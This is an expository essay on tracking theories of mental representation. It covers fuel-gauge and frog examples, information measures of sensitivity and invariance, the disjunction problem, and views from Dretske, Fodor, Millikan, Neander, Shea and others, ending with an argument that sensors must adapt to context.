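# Tracking accounts of mental representation and the problem of context sensitivity

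## Representation, context sensitivity and stability: the basic notions

In the sciences of the mind, a representation is a state inside an animal, person or machine that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Neuroscientists, for example, explain a rat's turns in a maze by pointing to cells in the hippocampus whose firing represents where the rat is. Engineers similarly say that patterns of activity in the middle layers of artificial neural networks represent features of the input. Philosophers have long asked what makes such claims true. Why is a pattern of firing about a place in a maze, rather than something else or nothing at all?

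Tracking accounts hold that a mental state represents a thing because the two are dependably linked. Context sensitivity is a problem for these accounts because many of the states that seem to track things best respond differently to the same thing when circumstances change. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that such states represent nothing. Others hold that representation needs something stable, and still others reply that no system could track anything for long without adjusting to its circumstances. These three groups often use the same words for different things, so this section begins by defining its terms.

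### The parts of a representation

An ordinary fuel gauge illustrates most of the vocabulary. A float sits on the fuel in the tank, its height sets an electrical resistance, and the resulting current moves a needle on the dashboard. The needle's position is the *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, here the amount of fuel left. The *mapping* is the rule that links amounts of fuel to needle positions. In older cars, the shape of the parts fixes this rule. HowStuffWorks' *Microprocessor-controlled Gauges* explains that in newer cars a microprocessor compares the float's position with a stored calibration curve. An engineer can therefore change the rule without altering the float or needle.

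A *consumer* is any downstream process that uses the vehicle to guide further processing or behaviour. The driver is one, but a trip computer that calculates the remaining miles from the fuel signal is a better model for what happens inside a brain, because it understands nothing. Shea (2018) makes the general point in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that a consumer need not read or interpret the vehicle, only react to it in a particular way.

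*Misrepresentation* occurs when the vehicle is present but what it represents is absent or different. If a fuel gauge's float sticks, the needle can stay at half while the tank runs dry. Shea holds that any good theory of content must account for the capacity to misrepresent, since psychologists explain success by correct representation and failure by incorrect representation. For example, a rat whose hippocampal cells misrepresent its location sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. This is puzzling because whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat is, which seems to make no difference to how one neuron drives the next.

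The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes a mental state's content from its target. When someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat, the state's content is *cat*, its target on that occasion is the paper, and the error is the mismatch between them. Smoke, by contrast, is a sign of fire but cannot misrepresent it.

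Some errors involving a gauge come from the person reading it. Williams (2005), in *Fuel Tank Capacity and Gas Pump Accuracy*, an article for the US standards institute NIST, describes motorists with an 18-gallon tank who see the needle at half, pump in more than 9 gallons and complain that the pump has cheated them. But manufacturers often set "Full" a little below the tank's real capacity and "Empty" a little above the point where the fuel runs out, so a needle at half need not mean that the tank holds half its rated volume. The needle is where the designers intended, but the driver has used the wrong mapping from needle position to fuel volume. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, count such "misuse" of good information as a distinct kind of misrepresentation. In their example, a person wearing prism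 glasses reaches to one side of a cup even though their visual system preserves the information about where it is.

The gauge is a poor model in one respect. Its needle represents the fuel level because people built it and read it that way. Nobody gave the cells of the hippocampus their meaning, so a theory of content for brains has to explain that meaning without appealing to a designer's intention.

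### The simple tracking view and its puzzle

The simple tracking view is that a state represents X when X reliably causes it, or when it reliably varies with X. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*, report that neuroscientists favour the correlational version. Robins and De Brigard think this version fails as it stands, partly because it leaves no room for misrepresentation and partly because many natural states vary together without one being about the other. More developed tracking theories require a function as well as a correlation. The problem of context sensitivity affects the simple view first and, in a modified form, the more developed theories too.

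In Williams's example, when a car stands on a hill or goes round a bend, the fuel moves to one side of the tank and the gauge's needle shifts, though the amount of fuel is the same. A given needle position therefore goes with one volume on the flat and another on a slope. It is easy to say which volume the position reliably varies with, because most roads are nearly level and the designers had level roads in mind. A neuron in the visual cortex has no designer, and for many neurons there is no obvious standard context either, since contrast, neighbouring stimuli and the animal's current task can all alter the response to the same edge. If reliable variation makes a state a representation, and the variation holds only within a context, defenders of the simple view have to deny that the state represents the edge or explain which contexts count.

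### Vehicle, content and mapping can change separately

Critics who call a representation "unstable" can mean at least three things, because the vehicle, the content and the mapping can each change while another stays the same.

Suppose a garage replaces a fuel gauge's needle with a column of lit bars. This changes the representational vehicle but not the content, which is still the fuel in the tank. The mapping can also keep its form, with a half-full tank lighting half the bars.

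If the mechanic instead disconnects the needle from the float and wires it to the engine's temperature sensor, the representational vehicle, the needle with its positions on the dial, stays the same, but the content is now temperature. The rule can again keep the same form, with the lowest temperature in the range at the bottom of the scale and the highest at the top.

Finally, suppose the mechanic leaves the hardware alone and loads a new calibration curve, so that the middle of the dial corresponds to 7 gallons instead of 9. The vehicle is still the same needle and its content is still fuel, so only the mapping has changed.

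In the last case, "content" can mean the quantity that a vehicle represents (fuel) or the particular value (9 gallons). Under a new curve, the needle still represents fuel, but its positions correspond to different values. With 9 gallons in the tank, the needle now stands higher than before. A consumer that uses the new curve still gets 9, but one that uses the old curve gets too high a figure. So whether a change of mapping does any harm depends on whether the consumer's way of reading the needle changes with it. Anyone who argues that representation requires stability therefore has to specify what must stay the same, for which consumer, and over what period. The slope changes the needle's reading temporarily, within minutes, whereas a wearing resistor might change it permanently over years.

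The needle's fall as the engine burns fuel is not one of these cases. The needle is moving from state to state under a fixed mapping, as it should.

### Context sensitivity, with a worked case

Let X be the thing represented, R the response and C some other condition. The response is context sensitive, with respect to X and C, when for at least one value x the probabilities of the responses differ between two contexts:

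P(R | X = x, C = c₁) ≠ P(R | X = x, C = c₂).

To test for context sensitivity, we have to hold X fixed, and here X is the amount of fuel. If a driver fills up every Saturday, the needle will be lower on Fridays than on Sundays, but the gauge is not sensitive to the day of the week, because the needle is lower only when there is less fuel in the tank. The gauge is context sensitive because the needle moves when the car is on a slope, even though the amount of fuel stays the same.

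The definition also makes context sensitivity relative to the choice of X. The needle is sensitive to slope if X is the volume of fuel, but not if X is the height of the fuel at the float, because the needle follows that height on any road. Philosophers call this choice the problem of distal and proximal content, and Shea lists it among the ways a theory can fail to deliver determinate contents. Saying that the needle represents height at the float would remove the context sensitivity, but it would also remove the error on the hill, even though volume determines when a driver runs out of fuel.

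The smallest case that shows the difficulty has three binary variables. X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The context C is also 0 or 1, independently of X. The response R equals X when C = 0 and the reverse of X when C = 1. Logicians call this rule exclusive or, since R is 1 exactly when X and C differ.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. Before anyone looks at R, the uncertainty about X is also 1 bit. Suppose first that C is 1 in half of all cases. Among the cases with R = 1, half have X = 1 and C = 0, and the other half have X = 0 and C = 1. Seeing R = 1 therefore leaves the odds on X at fifty-fifty, as does seeing R = 0. The uncertainty about X is still 1 bit, so R alone carries 0 bits about X. But anyone who also knows C can work out X from R without error, because X equals R when C = 0 and is the opposite of R when C = 1.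 Given C, R therefore carries 1 bit about X, which is all of the initial uncertainty.

Now let C be 1 in only 10% of cases, with the wiring untouched. R matches X nine times in ten. The uncertainty about X that remains after seeing R is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so R alone carries about 0.53 bits about X. Given C it still carries 1 bit. If the inverting context became the usual one, at 90%, the figure would again be 0.53, only now the best guess would be the reverse of R. The information that R carries by itself depends on how often each context comes up, and nothing inside the device has to change for it to go from half a bit to nothing.

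### Four dimensions of representation

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence neuroscientists offer for claiming that a neural response represents a feature. They find four relations, three of which they express with the same information measures. H(X) is the uncertainty about X, I(X;R) is the amount by which R reduces it, and a vertical bar means "given".

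- Sensitivity is I(X;R) / H(X), the share of the uncertainty about X that R removes. It is high when an observer can infer X from R. Researchers usually estimate it by training a decoder, a statistical model that predicts X from R, and a weak decoder will underestimate it.
- Specificity is I(X;R) / H(R), the share of the variation in R that X accounts for. Noise, arousal or a wandering mind can lower it while sensitivity stays high.
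- Invariance to C is 1 − I(C;R|X) / H(R|X). It is 1 when C accounts for none of the variation in R that is left over once X is fixed.
- Functionality is causal and has no formula of this kind. A response is functional when later processes get their information about X from it. The best evidence comes from intervening on R directly. In monkeys, stimulating neurons in the visual area MT that prefer one direction of motion biases the animal's report towards that direction.

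We can also compute the first two within each context and average the results, which gives sensitivity and specificity conditional on C. The measures have the following values for the binary device.

| Measure | C = 1 in 50% of cases | C = 1 in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of R to X | 0 | 0.53 |
| Specificity of R to X | 0 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity to X, given C | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity to X, given C | 1 | 1 |
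| Invariance to C | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity to whether X and C differ | 1 | 1 |

When the contexts are evenly split, the response fails on sensitivity, specificity and invariance, but it is perfectly sensitive and specific once C is given. Pohl and colleagues work through this case in a supplement and conclude that R represents the exclusive or of X and C, to which it is perfectly sensitive and specific, rather than either X or C alone.

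That conclusion is natural for evenly split contexts, but it looks less secure in the right-hand column, where invariance is still 0 although R now agrees with X nine times in ten. This is because invariance compares the variation that C explains with all the variation left over after X, and in a noiseless device C explains all of that remainder, however small. If C were 1 once in a million cases, invariance would still be 0. A noiseless fuel gauge whose needle moves slightly on steep hills also has zero invariance to slope, and it would be odd to infer that it doesn't represent fuel. A score of 0 shows that context affects the response, but not how often or how much. Pohl and colleagues decline to say what a representation is. They offer the dimensions as a way of organising evidence, and they accept that a task-dependent response may still be a good candidate for a representation, since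 a brain may represent a feature only when it has to.

The example leaves functionality open because it stops at R and includes no consumer. Three different consumers would fit the same statistics. The first receives only R and acts as if R = 1 meant X = 1. It does well because C is rare, and one could then say that R represents X and misrepresents it in a tenth of cases. The second receives both R and C, reverses R when C = 1, and is never wrong about X. The third needs to know only whether X and C differ, perhaps because it checks two sensors for disagreement, so R gives it all the information it needs and is never in error. If use helps to determine content, the table is not enough to determine what R represents.

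The scores also depend on which conditions the researchers include. If they didn't think of C and their data mixed contexts evenly, they would find no relation between R and X and might stop looking for one. Pohl and colleagues describe the opposite mistake. If red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and green ones don't, researchers will take a response to colour for a response to ripeness until they include a variety that is ripe when green.

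Real neurons rarely invert their responses outright, but they raise a similar problem. Individual neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond differently to the same edge at different contrasts. Decoders can still recover the edge's orientation at any contrast from the activity of the whole population. Pohl and colleagues say more work is needed on how later areas of the brain do this, if they do.

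### Different uses of the word

Part of the disagreement over context-sensitive states comes from the word "representation". *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025) discusses a survey by the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, who collected about 800 responses from philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists. Respondents read descriptions of experiments and rated whether the brain activity represented the stimulus. Many chose ratings near the middle. Respondents were also very reluctant to call anything a misrepresentation, even when activity that normally goes with faces occurred in front of a house. Machery infers that neuroscientists use one word for both representations and mere signs, as smoke is a sign of fire. Rosa Cao, another participant in the discussion, doubts that the survey captured the ways researchers use the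 word confidently.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *'Neuronal representation' is not a defective concept*, think we should expect the ambiguity while nobody knows what a finished explanation of perception or memory will look like. They point out that cells in the retina respond to pressure on the eyeball as well as to light, yet scientists say these cells represent only light, because light is what connects them to seeing. So neuroscientists at least sometimes identify content by more than correlation.

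Baker and colleagues sort uses of "representation" into three levels, and whether R represents X in the binary device has a different answer at each. At the first level, common in machine learning, a representation is any state that carries information about something, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At this level, R represents X when inverting contexts are rare but not when they make up half of the cases. This level has no notion of misrepresentation.

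That notion enters at the second level, where a representation must carry information that is useful for the system's goals, or hold it in a format the system could use, or both. A common test of format is whether a linear decoder, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, can extract the feature. Probes used on artificial networks are often linear decoders. No linear decoder given R and C can get X right in all four combinations, so on this test X is not fully available even though R and C together determine it. Pohl and colleagues are sceptical of imposing such a limit in advance, because single neurons already compute nonlinear functions.

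At the third level, which many philosophers and some neuroscientists have in mind, R represents X only if R has causal effects downstream. To test this, one would have to intervene by switching R to its other value while holding X and C fixed, then see whether the system behaves as if X had changed.

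## Tracking: from reliable causation to the function of tracking

Jerry Fodor called the causal version of the simple tracking view the "crude causal theory". It holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Few philosophers defend it unmodified, because it leaves no room for misrepresentation. Later tracking accounts are meant to allow for error while keeping some link between a state and its causes, so each has to specify which of a state's possible causes determine its content. Nearly all of them use a clause about normal or favourable conditions to do this, and context sensitivity makes that clause hard to interpret.

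### Why the crude theory leaves no room for error

Robert Cummins sets out the difficulty in *Covariance II* (1989), a chapter of his *Meaning and Mental Representation*. Suppose someone has an internal symbol that we take to mean *dog*, and a cat called Graycat sets it off. This is a mistake only if the symbol does mean *dog*. But on the crude theory, the symbol's causes determine its meaning. Since Graycat is one of them, the symbol must mean *dog or cat*, or perhaps *dog or Graycat*, and so it was correct. Any evidence that the symbol misrepresents Graycat is, on this theory, better evidence that we have misidentified its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake can be made correct by adding its cause to a disjunction (a list joined by "or").

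Counting only reliable causes would not exclude all errors because, as Cummins points out, some errors are perfectly reliable. If a person always takes shrews for mice, then shrews reliably set off that person's *mouse* symbol. Even a single slip, like the one Graycat caused, becomes reliable once we describe the circumstances in enough detail, because the same cat in the same light at the same distance would presumably have the same effect again. So a cause is reliable only relative to some set of conditions, and the crude theory doesn't specify any.

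The standard animal example is the frog. Cells in its visual system fire when something small and dark moves nearby, and the frog snaps. In a pond, this catches flies, but the frog will also snap at a BB, a small metal pellet for an air gun. *Representation Re-construed*, a paper defending the way cognitive scientists ascribe representations, notes that the crude theory gives the frog's signal the content *fly-or-BB*. On that theory, a frog that swallowed BBs would have made no perceptual mistake. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, lists three other contents that theorists have proposed for the signal: *fly*, *food*, and *something small, dark and moving*. He reports no consensus on which is right, even among theorists who broadly agree about what determines content.

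There are many other causes to exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* mentions LSD, electrodes in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", all of which might set off a *dog* symbol. The image of a dog on the retina is harder to exclude, because it is present every time someone sees a dog, however good the conditions.

### Error as a departure from good conditions

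An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate when conditions are normal. Dennis Stampe proposed a version of this in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with tree rings. Twelve rings mean that a tree lived for 12 years, provided the weather was normal. If one season was too harsh for a new ring to form, the count is a year short. Similarly, a fox in fog may trigger someone's *dog* symbol, but fog is not a normal condition for seeing, so foxes are not part of the symbol's content.

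Appealing to normal viewing conditions doesn't help much with the frog. A pellet in good light is as visible as a fly, so those conditions do not exclude it. Stipulating that normal conditions include no pellets would be choosing the conditions to fit the content we wanted. Defining normal conditions as those in which the state is correct would explain representation in terms of itself.

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) replaced causes with probabilities. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives the definition as follows. A state v indicates i when

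P(i | v) = 1,

given the laws of nature and the "channel conditions", the background circumstances under which the signal travels. Here i is the smallest set of situations such that at least one of them must obtain whenever v occurs. An indicator is therefore never wrong. If horses sometimes set off a farmer's *cow* state, the state indicates only *cow or horse*, and the disjunction problem is back.

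Dretske first tried to solve it with a learning period, during which the state occurs only when a cow is present. The farmer comes to rely on the state, and later, in worse conditions, it can occur without a cow. Cummins objects that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever reaching perfection, and that the proposal leaves out anything innate. Another problem is that if a horse wandering past during the learning period would have set off the state, then the state was not a perfect indicator of cows even then.

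In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske turned from what a state indicates to what it has the *function* of indicating. Rupert describes how a state acquires this function. The farmer's state indicates *cow or horse*, and it sometimes causes a movement, such as fetching a milking stool. The movement fails if the animal is a horse, but succeeds if it is a cow, and success strengthens the connection between state and movement. Once successes with cows have reinforced this connection, the state has the function of indicating cows. Horses can still trigger it, but this now counts as an error. On this theory, the frog's signal means *fly* or *food*, so long as the rewards of catching flies help to maintain the snap. If experience makes no difference to the snap, the function must come from something other than learning.

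In a 1986 paper that Cummins discusses, Dretske illustrates the remaining difficulty with a marine bacterium that has tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so the magnets steer the bacterium down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have reversed magnets, which also steer them down. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims up and dies. This is misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating the direction of oxygen-free water. If their function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they still indicate it correctly, and nothing is misrepresented.

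Dretske thought that we would have to choose the water as the content only for a more complex creature. Suppose a temperature sensor and the magnets both feed a single internal switch that changes the creature's direction. The switch doesn't covary with the field alone or with temperature alone, so neither can be what it has the function of indicating. If the creature can also learn new cues, there isn't even a fixed list of cues to put into a disjunction. Cummins grants that this is progress, but he thinks the word "function" adds nothing to the argument. Dretske excludes a content whenever the state would fail to covary with it in optimal conditions, so he still needs an account of optimal conditions. Cummins doubts that such an account is possible without circularity, because whether a cat sets off a *cat* symbol depends on attention and stored knowledge, and computational theories of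 the mind explain both with representations.

### Error as dependence on another cause

Fodor wanted a theory that doesn't appeal to normal conditions. He started from what he called robustness. *Fodor*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains this as the way a symbol can mean *cow* even though other things also cause it. His solution, asymmetric dependence, is that the other things cause the symbol only because the one that fixes its content does, and not the other way round. Shrews, for example, set off someone's *mouse* symbol only because they look like mice. If mice didn't set it off, shrews wouldn't either. But if the person learned to tell the two apart, shrews would stop setting it off and mice would continue to. The symbol therefore means *mouse*, and a shrew that sets it off causes an error.

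Cummins's objection concerns how we evaluate these two conditionals. Both animals set off the symbol by looking mousey, so we can break either animal's connection to the symbol by changing how that animal looks or by breaking the link between mousey looks and the symbol. If we break the link, both connections fail. If we change one animal's looks, the other animal's connection survives. We get an asymmetry only by breaking the link when we imagine mice failing to set off the symbol, and changing the looks when we imagine shrews failing to. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against using different rules for the two conditionals, but he finds it hard to believe that such a contrived condition explains why a symbol means *mouse*.

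Flies and pellets both set off the frog's signal by looking like small, dark, moving things. If the frog can't learn to tell them apart, then neither one's connection to the signal depends on the other's, and both depend on the signal's connection to small, dark, moving things. Asymmetric dependence then implies that the signal represents small, dark, moving things, and that the frog does not misrepresent the pellet, even though the pellet is a poor meal.

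### Functions from evolution: the consumer or the sensor?

Teleosemantics explains representation through biological function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Mental Representation* credits Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) with its first full formulation. On this view, the function of a part of an organism is to do what earlier parts of its type did that explains why they were copied. Hearts, for example, exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Since a heart can fail to pump, functions allow a distinction between working properly and malfunctioning, which reliable causation does not.

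Millikan looks first at the consumer of a representation. In her example, as Cummins presents it, a honeybee's dance sends other bees in a direction that corresponds to the dance's orientation. Evolution preserved the mechanism by which bees respond to dances because it led them to flowers often enough. The dance therefore represents flowers in that direction. More generally, a state represents the condition that must hold for its consumer to perform its function in the way that explains why the consumer evolved. Millikan calls cases where this happens Normal, with a capital N because they need not be common.

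Bees also need daylight, moderate wind and an absence of predators, yet the dance does not represent any of these. Millikan distinguishes the *basic factors* in a Normal case from its *background conditions*. Cummins explains the difference with the law for the period of a pendulum,

T = 2π√(l/g),

where l is its length and g the strength of gravity. We can start from this law and add the effects of friction and air resistance. But we can't start from friction and add length afterwards, because there is no such thing as how a pendulum would swing if it had no length. Flowers are basic to the bees' success in a similar way. Many flights must have met no predators and also found no flowers, and those flights did nothing to preserve the response to dances.

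Millikan's theory gives the frog's representation the content *food*. The frog's digestive and motor systems needed something nourishing in the past, so a pellet causes an error even though it looks just like a fly. The theory also gives the bacterium's magnets the content *oxygen-free water that way*, because the bacterium's ancestors survived by reaching safe water rather than by swimming north.

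Cummins's main objection is that Millikan's theory makes content depend on history. If a machine copied a person atom by atom, the copy would have no evolutionary past, so on this theory its states would represent nothing. Yet in any psychology experiment the copy would serve as well as the original. Cummins considers this fatal for computational theories of the mind, which treat two systems running the same program on the same data as cognitively the same. He adds that biologists seldom know the history in advance. If bees always followed the dance to a pile of rocks, milled around and went home, he thinks we would be justified in saying that the dance represented rocks, even without knowing why it evolved. Millikan can accept that we usually discover content through correlations while denying that content consists in them. The copied person is a more serious problem for her, and how serious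 depends on whether a theory of representation has to serve the kind of psychology Cummins has in mind.

Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) focuses on the sensor instead. On her account, a sensory state represents X when the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to X. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to a certain visible pattern. Being nourishing is not visible and does not cause the cells to fire, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving. This fits the way neuroscientists describe the cells. When the frog snaps at a pellet, then, the signal is correct even though the pellet is not food. The theory does allow for misrepresentation in other cases, such as when a damaged cell fires at nothing. But anyone who wants misrepresentation to explain why the frog eats pellets will think that the signal should count as incorrect in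 that case too.

Millikan and Neander thus agree that functions come from evolution but disagree about what the frog represents. To settle content, we also have to decide which system's function counts, and this choice will matter more for a context-sensitive state than it does for the frog.

### Functions from tasks and from explanations

Shea starts from what the whole system achieves. He defines a system's *task functions* as outcomes that it produces robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions, and that it was either designed to produce or that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by contributing to the organism's survival. On his account, an internal state represents X when its correlation with X directly explains how the system performs its task functions.

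Because of the word "directly", Shea's theory favours content about prey over content about the retinal image. The frog's signal correlates with a pattern on the retina, but this helps to explain how the frog gets fed only because the pattern correlates with something edible outside. The correlation with prey explains the frog's success without a further step. A pellet therefore causes an error. It is less clear whether the theory favours *fly* or *food*, since catching flies was a way of getting food. Shea thinks that a theory of content should leave some indeterminacy in cases like this. The objection about copied people also applies to his theory, because most of the functions it relies on depend on history. He replies that a copy has no task functions when it is created but acquires them once survival and learning have had time to act. Content then still requires a history, but a shorter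 one.

Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, removes it. He starts from the common ground that a representation of X has the function of tracking X, then adopts Cummins's (1975) definition of function, on which a part's function is whatever it does that helps to explain some capacity of the system containing it. A neural component x therefore represents X, *relative to an explanation A*, when x can track X and A adequately explains one of the system's capacities partly by appeal to x's tracking of X.

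Hacohen's example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady while our heads move. Fluid in the canals of the inner ear lags behind the head and bends hair cells, which changes the firing rate of certain nerve fibres. The brain uses this signal to turn the eyes the opposite way. The firing rate correlates with head velocity, but also with fluid velocity and the state of the hair cells, and every link in this chain is necessary for the reflex. The standard explanation of the reflex appeals to head velocity, so relative to that explanation the fibres represent head velocity. If one person's fibres do not follow the head's motion, they fail to do what fibres of this type do according to the explanation, and Hacohen counts this as misrepresentation.

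He also allows one component to represent different things relative to different explanations. The frog's signal might represent prey in an explanation of how frogs feed, and something small, dark and moving in an explanation of how they pick out objects from a background. This seems a reasonable account of why theorists haven't been able to agree about the frog. But Neander identified a problem with it. If a researcher's aims help determine what a brain state represents, then we can't use brain states to explain how the researcher came to have aims without circularity. Hacohen accepts this. He wants to account for the representations that neuroscientists posit, and he denies that these must also explain how thought in general comes to be about anything.

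A different worry is that explanatory aims make functions a matter of taste. The philosopher Justin Garson remarks that he would like retractable claws, but that lacking them doesn't mean his hands malfunction. Hacohen replies that a function requires a successful explanation as well as an interest. Retractable claws can't explain any actual human capacity.

### Is a detector only a relay?

William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) raises a different problem for tracking accounts. Even if a theory solves the disjunction problem and identifies X as what a state tracks, Ramsey doubts that the state therefore *represents* X. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and has the function of doing so, but we can explain why the gun fires without saying that the pin represents the trigger. The pin is a causal relay between the trigger and the shot. Ramsey thinks that many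 of the detectors neuroscientists describe are relays too, and that calling them representations adds nothing to the causal description.

He also objects to Dretske's assumption that if a system recruits a component because it carries information, then carrying information is the component's function. One might doubt this because a gunmaker chooses a firing pin whose motion depends on the trigger, but the pin's function is to strike the cartridge.

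Rupert first replies that part of Ramsey's argument proves too much. On Rupert's reconstruction, Ramsey argues that because correlation and causation occur throughout nature, in thermostats and immune systems as well as brains, they can't give mental representations a distinctive explanatory role. Electrostatic forces also occur throughout nature, and they drive the copying of DNA into RNA, but biologists don't conclude that nucleic acids have no distinctive role in biology.

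Rupert recognises that this reply doesn't address Ramsey's main concern, which is that detectors do the same job as firing pins. He answers that a tracking state becomes a mental representation only if it belongs to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, helps direct behaviour towards the thing it tracks, and owes this role to distinctively cognitive processes such as learning from error. His example is the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex, whose firing triggers no fixed response. They help a person to see a table, and the person may then put a cup on it or push it against a door to keep out an intruder. Mentioning the edges these cells track helps explain why the same cells contribute to such different actions, because the edges are what the actions have in common.

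*Representation Re-construed* offers another reply, that scientists ascribe representations only to things they see as organisms with their own goals and behaviour, which is why they ascribe them to frogs and not to guns. This may well describe how scientists talk, but as the paper acknowledges, it concerns when people ascribe representations rather than what makes a state a representation. Rupert's reply is more useful against Ramsey, although it concedes that tracking alone is not enough and that whether a detector represents anything depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A frog whose signal triggered a snap and nothing else would remain a borderline case.

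### What "normal conditions" leave open

All the historical theories include background conditions. In Dretske's theory these are the channel conditions, and what a state indicates depends on them. In the binary device, for example, the context C determines whether the response R copies X or reverses it. If C is a channel condition fixed at 0, then R = 1 indicates that X = 1. If C is fixed at 1, the same state indicates that X = 0. If C varies while the device is running, it is no longer a fixed channel condition, and R = 1 indicates only that X and C differ. On Dretske's definition, R = 1 can therefore indicate three different things, and we cannot tell which without knowing which conditions belong to the channel.

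According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor raised a related question in 1984: if a symbol means *dog* in good light, why should it still mean *dog* in poor light, instead of whatever sets it off there? Theories that appeal to functions can explain this, because a function doesn't lapse when conditions deteriorate. A heart still has the function of pumping blood during a heart attack. But this explanation relies on good conditions having priority over bad ones, so it doesn't work when the mapping differs between two equally normal contexts.

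Neurons in V1 are in this position. A moderate firing rate can result from a faint edge at the neuron's preferred angle or from a sharp edge at a slightly different angle, and animals ordinarily see both. The visual system seems to have the function of producing this firing rate in response to either edge, so the disjunction problem returns for Neander's approach. Excluding abnormal conditions can't solve it, because neither cause is abnormal. A defender of the approach could say that the whole population of neurons has the function of responding to the edge's angle, or that each neuron has the function of responding to a combination of angle and contrast. Both proposals are reasonable, but the first changes the vehicle and the second changes the content.

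Millikan's theory can better accommodate context sensitivity. Bees dance on a vertical comb, and the angle between the dance and the vertical matches the angle between the flowers and the sun. As the sun moves, the same flowers require a different dance, so the mapping from compass direction to dance changes through the day. The dance still works because the bees that follow it also set their course by the sun. In Millikan's terms, the sun's usual movement is a background condition and the flowers are a basic factor. The dance always gives direction relative to the sun, so in that sense the mapping never changes. But the dance's consumers need to reach the flowers, and they can do so only because they take the sun's position into account. By contrast, the correct mapping between magnetic field and safe water is reversed in the transplanted bacterium's new home, but nothing in the bacterium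 registers the difference.

Shea's theory brings in context through the task. The correlation that gives a state its content need only raise the probability of X, and only within some region. A task function requires success in a range of external conditions, which may be easier for a system whose internal states adjust to those conditions. Shea also discusses representations that a system processes differently in different contexts, including activity in the prefrontal cortex when colour or motion influences a choice. Hacohen's theory lets content vary from one explanation to another, but this does not help when the mapping varies within a single explanation, as it does for an edge at different contrasts.

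The phrase "reliably, in normal conditions" can therefore mean two things. Ignoring noise, let f be a rule that maps each value of X to a response.

- Fixed mapping: there is one rule f such that, in every normal context c, R = f(X).
- Shifting mapping: in every normal context c there is some rule f_c such that R = f_c(X).

Any state that satisfies the fixed reading also satisfies the shifting one, but not vice versa. The binary device satisfies only the shifting reading, as does the bees' dance if X is compass direction. None of the historical definitions explicitly requires a fixed mapping. Dretske comes closest when he argues that a creature that learns new cues must have a "time-invariant function". But in his example, the internal switch keeps the function of indicating the same condition while the cues that trigger it change.

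The shifting reading is too weak by itself. The binary device satisfies it even when the contexts are evenly split, and R is then no guide to X for a consumer that doesn't also receive C. On a consumer-based theory, a state can represent X under a shifting mapping if its consumer shifts too, as the bees do. Theories based only on what causes the state need some other reason to count the shifting response as representing X at all.

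## The argument that tracking requires adapting to context

The bees' dance works even though its mapping shifts. A stronger claim, supported by two arguments, is that no system could track much for long unless its mappings shifted. The first, the argument from limited range, starts from the fact that a sensor can send only a small number of signals. The second, the argument from perceptual constancy, starts from the fact that quite different things can affect a sense organ in the same way. Both appeal to systems that take their surroundings into account, but only the first gives a reason why a state might have to respond differently to the thing it represents.

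### Few signals for a wide range

A neuron can produce only so many spikes (brief electrical pulses) per second, and each one costs energy. Gutierrez and Denève, in *Population adaptation in efficient balanced networks*, point out that sensory neurons have to work within these limits even though the strength of their inputs varies by orders of magnitude. The argument from limited range runs as follows:

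1. A sensor has only a few outputs that its consumer can tell apart.
2. In any one setting, X takes only a small part of the range of values that it takes across all settings.
3. The consumer needs to tell apart the values of X that occur in the current setting.
4. A fixed mapping spreads the outputs over the whole range, which leaves only a few for each setting.
5. So a sensor that serves its consumer well in every setting must change its mapping from one setting to the next.

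Suppose X is the intensity of light, which ranges from 1 to 1,000 units. An animal spends equal time in dusk (1 to 10 units), shade (10 to 100) and sunshine (100 to 1,000). Intensities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The animal's sensor has ten output levels and no noise. With a fixed mapping from intensity to output, each level covers roughly a doubling of intensity. About 3.3 levels fall within each setting, so one reading carries log₂(10/3) ≈ 1.74 bits about where X lies in that setting. In the shade, 18 units and 30 units produce the same output.

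If the sensor devotes all ten levels to the current setting, a reading carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits about where X lies. Each level now covers a rise of about 26%, and 18 units falls on the third level and 30 on the fifth. But the fifth level corresponds to about 3 units at dusk, 30 in the shade and 300 in sunshine. A consumer that needs the absolute intensity therefore also needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about which of the three settings holds.

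| What one reading provides | Fixed mapping | Adapting mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Levels available within a setting | about 3.3 | 10 |
| Bits about where X lies in the setting | 1.74 | 3.32 |
| Bits about which setting holds | 1.58 | 0 |
| Total bits about X | 3.32 | 3.32 |

(The split for the fixed mapping is approximate, because two of its levels straddle a boundary between settings.)

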